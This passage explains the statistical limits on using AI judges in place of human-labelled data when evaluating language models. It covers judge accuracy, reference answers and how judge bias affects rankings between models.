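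The proof assumes that each response and each verdict is either right or wrong, and that the trusted labels come from a random sample. It also assumes that the method ignores the content of the questions and is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.

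In the experiments with models available in 2024, gains above two were rare. With yes-or-no verdicts, they occurred only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below two for every model.

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge with half as many mistakes can multiply the value of the labels by up to four, and one with a tenth as many by up to 20. A judge with a reference can easily make fewer mistakes than the model, because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem. GLM-5.3-Flash solved only 85.5% of the PHYSICS test problems, but with the reference it seems to have marked at least 97% of the answers correctly, unless it and DeepSeek shared many errors. Experts then save more time on marking, but the result depends on the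 references they wrote. The PHYSICS audit had to correct the references for nearly a quarter of the problems.

A developer also can't measure a judge's bias once and apply the same correction to every model, because the judge may score one too high and another too low. If the developer knows only that the judge's verdicts are 90% accurate for each of two models, the errors could hide a true gap of up to 20 points between them. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, ranking models about two points apart would require agreement above 99%. A developer comparing models this close therefore needs a new random sample of trusted labels for each one.
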